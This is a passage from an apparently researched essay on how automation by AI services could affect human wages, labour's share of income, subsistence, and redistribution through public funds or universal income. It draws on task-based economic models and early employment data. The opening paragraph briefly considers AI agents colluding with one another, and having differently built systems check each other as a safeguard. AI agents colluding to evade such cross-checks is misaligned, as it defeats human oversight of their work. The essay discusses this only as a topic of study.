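Drexler's remedy is to have differently built systems check one another. Kim and colleagues provide an early estimate of how such variety might affect performance. On web research, teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average when they mixed different models than when they used only the strong one. Debating teams scored 2 points higher when mixed, mostly because of their strongest member. Kim and colleagues mixed models to improve performance and didn't test whether the mixed teams were less likely to collude. If variety does make agents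 safer, some firms will have to accept worse results to get it, while others may see almost no loss in performance.

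## 2024–2026: Human pay and income when AI takes over tasks

Drexler describes an economy in which AI services can take over any task, but he has no theory of what people would then earn. Economists' task-by-task models of automation can supply one. The result is a reconstruction, because the economists weren't writing about Drexler's services and his report doesn't use their models. The fit is still close, because the economists define artificial general intelligence by the tasks that AI systems can do. A collection of narrow services that covered every human task would therefore count, even if no single system were general.

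### Nine tasks and then the tenth

Suppose a product sells for 1 and takes one hour of each of ten tasks. If people do all ten, ten hours of work earn 1, so an hour's pay is 0.1. Developers then automate nine of the tasks at a cost of c an hour each, and only people can do the tenth. If people are scarce, producers bid against one another for them, and a person earns whatever is left after paying for the machines:

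human wage = 1 − 9c

When c is 0.1, a machine costs as much as the person it replaces, and the wage is still 0.1. The wage rises to 0.55 when c falls to 0.05, and to 0.91 when c falls to 0.01. The person works the same hour but now completes a whole product in it instead of a tenth of one.

Automating the first nine tasks raised the wage ninefold, to 0.91. Once a machine can also do the tenth task for 0.01, no producer will pay a person more than that, so the wage falls by almost 99 per cent, to 0.01.

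With ems, human pay would not rise first, because an em cheap enough to compete for one task can compete for all ten. The human wage stays at 0.1 until an hour of em work costs less, then falls with the em's running cost, as contract lawyers' pay fell to $30,000 in the earlier example. Workers in a services economy might have years of rising pay in which to save.

But the rise isn't guaranteed. If more people can do the tenth task than producers need, they compete for the work and pay stays low. The product may also get cheaper, since the same workforce can make ten times as much. If its price fell to 0.5, the wage with c at 0.01 would be 0.41 instead of 0.91.

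### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) replaces the ten tasks with a continuous range, ordered by how much computing power a machine needs for each. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a frontier that keeps rising. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. They are much smaller than the tasks in a job description. For example, writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it combines old tasks such as reading, evaluating and deciding. In this model, new kinds of jobs therefore don't give people new tasks that machines can't do.

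As the frontier rises, the available machines have to cover more tasks while people crowd into fewer. Labour stops being scarcer than machinery once machines can do this share of all tasks:

threshold = K ÷ (K + L)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to that case, using the degree of complementarity from their main simulations. Output and wages are both 1 when machines can do none of the tasks.

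| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. By 91 per cent it has fallen back to its starting level, although output is eleven times as high. So wages can collapse while some tasks still require people.

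More investment delays the collapse in wages. If machines can do 80 per cent of tasks and capital per worker doubles, the wage rises from 3.7 to 7.7, because each worker has more machinery to work with. Once machines can do every task, extra capital no longer raises wages. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of that race.

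| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

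The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a forecast that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios can't be used to predict when wages will fall. They do show that wages depend heavily on whether human work has an upper limit of difficulty. If it does, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

If it doesn't, wage growth depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages eventually grow by 2 per cent a year if developers automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18 per cent if they automate 9 per cent. At an automation rate of 15 per cent, wage growth drops to 6 per cent, and above 18 per cent wages stop growing.

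Pay therefore depends partly on how developers build AI. Adding services one at a time would move the frontier gradually. A general model that improves at many tasks at once is more like the bout of automation, and Korinek and Suh suggest that the rapid rise of language models may be an example. Their economic model assumes that employers can separate tasks at no cost. If Hanson is right that the remaining tasks are hard to separate, people may keep whole jobs for longer, then lose them all at once to a system that can do every task involved.

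The gains would also be uneven. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of people who can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else competes with machines. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a milder split over a shorter period. In its most extreme scenario, AI raises output by 32 per cent by 2030 but leaves pay in cognitive jobs 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been otherwise. Pay in other jobs grows faster than it would without AI.

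### What an hour of work buys

A wage of 0.01 need not mean destitution, because its value depends on prices. If machines do all ten tasks for 0.01 each, the product costs 0.10 to make, and competition between producers should push its price towards that. An hour's pay then buys a tenth of a product, as it did when people did all the work. The wage in the table returns to 1 for the same reason.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a somewhat more hopeful result. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that a finite amount of computing power is enough to do any kind of work and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. If both assumptions hold, a person's wage can't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to replace her at the most demanding work she can do.

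Suppose the tenth task needs ten times as much computing power as each of the others, so a machine does it for 0.10. The product now costs 0.19. A person who specialises in the tenth task earns 0.10 an hour, which buys just over half a product. That is about five times what she could buy before automation. She gains because machines have made the other nine tasks cheap, while her own work still saves a lot of computing power.

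Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI, because some of them could otherwise withdraw to a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way for the old pay. Individuals can still lose a lot. Someone whose rare skill commands a high price loses that premium once machines can do every task that requires it. If computing power is the constraint, wages adjust gradually, because there isn't enough of it to automate everything at once. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, there may be plenty of idle computing power when someone finds the method, and pay can drop overnight.

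Even where pay doesn't fall, labour's share of income falls towards zero, because the value of all human work stays fixed while computing power keeps growing.

Computing power is still scarce enough to limit how many workers the most advanced AI models could replace. *Economic impact of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using these models, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide. But the same memory could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so scarce hardware would protect only the jobs that need the best models.

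### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Restrepo's no-AGI zone works only if people there can produce without competing for anything that machines also need. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) warns against assuming that average wages will keep rising alongside automation, as they have so far. Past machines replaced people at some tasks and left them others, whereas Barnett defines AGI as technology that can substitute for people in all tasks.

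Suppose every product also needs energy, which cost almost nothing when people did all ten tasks. Demand from billions of machines then raises its price until each product uses 0.10 worth of energy. The product now costs 0.20, so a wage of 0.01 buys 0.05 of it. A person who needs 0.06 of a product to survive for each hour she works could live on the old wage but not on this one. Moving to a no-AGI zone doesn't help, because energy would cost her the same there.

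Korinek and Suh's results change if output depends even slightly on minerals and other fixed resources. When these resources have a 10 per cent share of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. More capital can't prevent this, because it would depend on the same fixed resources.

By contrast, if machines also do research, productivity can rise fast enough to lift wages again, even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh didn't combine research and fixed resources in one model, so they can't show which effect would be stronger. The subsistence argument depends on whether better technology saves land and energy faster than machines use them up.

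In Hanson's em economy, wages fall towards an em's running cost. Low pay has a different cause in a services economy, where wages follow the cost of a machine. Whether a person can live on those wages depends on how machines affect the prices of food and housing.

### Work that customers want from people

Wages could also stay up if customers insist on a human, the exception Hanson allowed for in 2001. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce.

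Work that buyers accept only from people could provide a large income. In the last row of the wage table, each worker earns 1 and the owners of capital receive 10 per worker. If the owners spent a fifth of that on such work, they would pay about 2 per worker, twice the wage in the table.

Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human provider. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still choose a human. He treats the human touch as an advantage that enough computing power can overcome. On that assumption, people may keep working in hospitality or live performance for a long time, but only while they charge less than a machine would cost. If some customers would refuse a machine at any price, his limit on wages doesn't apply to the people who serve them.

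Customers' tastes can also change. Korinek and Megan Juelfs had earlier used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society might reserve for humans even after machines could do it. They noted that this restriction might become hard to defend if AI judges were shown to be fairer.

A government could instead reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh tested this by slowing automation from year 14 onwards in their 20-year scenario. Wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The economy lost little output at first, but eventually it produced only a small fraction of what it could have.

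### What the evidence shows so far

Epoch AI measured what it costs for AI to reach a given level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, c in the ten-task example would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 in about eleven months. Hanson's 2001 model, by comparison, had computer prices halving every two years.

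Finishing a job takes more than passing a benchmark, however. A firm also pays for checking, failed attempts and connecting the model to its own systems, and these costs need not fall as quickly. Firms may also switch to better, more expensive models as they appear.

Pay and employment have changed much less. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

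Experienced workers had no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap among young workers came from less hiring rather than more departures, and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers.

This looks like an early stage of the ten-task example, in which machines take over the work of junior staff and complement senior staff. But the example predicts large changes in pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost none. In exposed jobs, pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed with their employer, and starting pay rose slightly faster for older recruits. Their data cover only base pay, so they would not show a larger bonus for a senior programmer. Employers may also adjust hiring before they change pay.

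The study also cannot show that AI caused the gap. For young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points worse after allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and part of the later decline reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large national survey. However, the decline continued well after the pandemic boom had unwound and was still growing in 2026.

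Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on unemployment in the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than usual for summer, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

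The two studies can both be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. A household survey may also be too small to detect a moderate effect on one age group.

Other explanations are still possible. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that unemployment in June was 5.7 per cent among recent graduates and 4.1 per cent among all workers, but it quotes economists who disagree about the cause. Remote work is one possible cause, since it may make employers less willing to train beginners, and Fairlie and Wu found some link between it and graduate unemployment in 2026. *You’re (not) Hired*, a study of government employment records, links AI exposure with less hiring of young workers across most sectors, but also finds signs that the trends began to shift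 around the start of the pandemic.

The evidence suggests that AI may be making it harder to start some careers. It doesn't yet show either the large rise or the collapse in pay that task models allow for.

### Who receives the income

When machines do all ten tasks, the hardware for each product costs 0.10. Buyers used to pay 1 for the product, and who gets the 0.90 difference depends on where competition is weak.

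| Situation | Machine price per task | Product price | Who gains the 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of hardware and many competing models | 0.01 | 0.10 | Users, through lower prices |
| Scarce hardware | 0.10 | 1.00 | Owners of hardware |
| One developer adds a fee of 0.05 per task | 0.06 | 0.60 | The developer gets 0.50 and users get 0.40 |

Korinek and Suh expect high returns on hardware to be temporary, though possibly long-lasting. While chips are scarce, investors pay to make more, until computing earns no more than other capital. A developer can keep charging its fee only while rivals can't offer an equally good model. The price of a given level of performance has fallen rapidly, which suggests that this advantage has been short-lived so far, at least for older abilities. Income from land and scarce minerals could last much longer, because nobody can make more of them.

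In every row of the table, a person who competes with the machine earns the machine's price per task, so an hour of work buys a tenth of the product. People who live entirely on this wage don't benefit from cheaper products, because their pay has fallen as far as prices. People with other money do benefit, since savings of 100 would buy 100 products at the old price and 1,000 at the lowest one.

An em economy would divide its income differently from a services economy, because ems own whatever they earn above their running costs. If an em that costs $30,000 a year to run earns $40,000, it can save the other $10,000 and eventually buy shares and land. If an AI service did the same work, that money would go to its owner or its clients. Humans as a group would therefore keep all the wealth in a services economy, while Hanson expects their share to shrink as ems save. But a few humans could own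 nearly all of it, and the rest would depend on them much as Hanson's humans depend on ems.

### Living without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would make most people vastly better off even if wages fell below subsistence, because people also have other sources of income, such as investments. All three work on automating jobs at the company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is plausible for average income, but whether it holds for most people depends on who owns the investments, or on what governments do for those who own none.

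How much a person would need to own to live on the income depends on the return on capital. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital earns 40 per cent a year after wear and tear once wages have collapsed. At that rate, $60,000 of savings would provide $24,000 a year indefinitely. At a more ordinary 5 per cent, the same income would require $480,000. The high return follows from the productivity figure they chose, so it would be risky to rely on it when planning a pension. Hanson expected retirees' assets to double every month, so they would need less savings.

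A government could extend ownership to people without savings by setting up a public fund that buys a share of the economy's capital and pays everyone a dividend. In the last row of the wage table, wages are 1 and capital income is 10 per worker. A fund that owned a tenth of all capital could pay each worker 1, doubling her income. To bring her income back to the peak wage of 4.7, the fund would have to own 37 per cent. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

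His other suggestion is a universal income. Taxing capital income at 37 per cent would raise as much as the fund, if the tax didn't discourage investment or drive it abroad. An advantage of taxes and transfers is that a government can adjust them as events unfold. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues for adaptable policy because the scenarios for wages differ so much. But much of the new income may go to people in other countries, as Hanson warned about taxing the winners.

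All these schemes require the owners of capital either to accept them or to lose a political fight over them. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that the owners might accept because, if AI can multiply the world's resources, almost everyone can gain enormously by sharing them, and fighting for a larger share would put those gains at risk. The title refers to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

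Suppose two groups each have 1 unit of wealth, and AI can turn their total of 2 into 2,000. If they share, each gets 1,000. A group that tries to take everything gets 2,000 if it wins but keeps only its original 1 if it loses. If each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to the group, sharing brings nearly ten doublings and winning adds only one more. Fighting is then worthwhile only if the group's chance of winning is above about 91 per cent.

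The argument works well between rivals who can hurt each other, such as two powerful countries. It is weaker between the owners of AI and people who have lost their wages, because the owners might have a much better than 91 per cent chance of winning. The argument shows that generosity would cost the owners little, but it doesn't give them a reason to be generous.

Individuals need to buy shares before wages fall, because most people can save only out of their pay and share prices will rise once investors expect the change. Governments have a similar reason to start public funds early, since many rely heavily on taxing wages. Transfers can begin when people lose their income, but it would take years to set up the powers to tax capital and the international agreements that make such taxes hard to avoid.

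The kind of bargain Drexler hopes for also has to be made early, while workers still have valuable labor to withhold. Restrepo points out that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI economy nobody would miss their work. A strike would then put no pressure on owners, so people without capital would have to rely on votes and laws that were already difficult to repeal.
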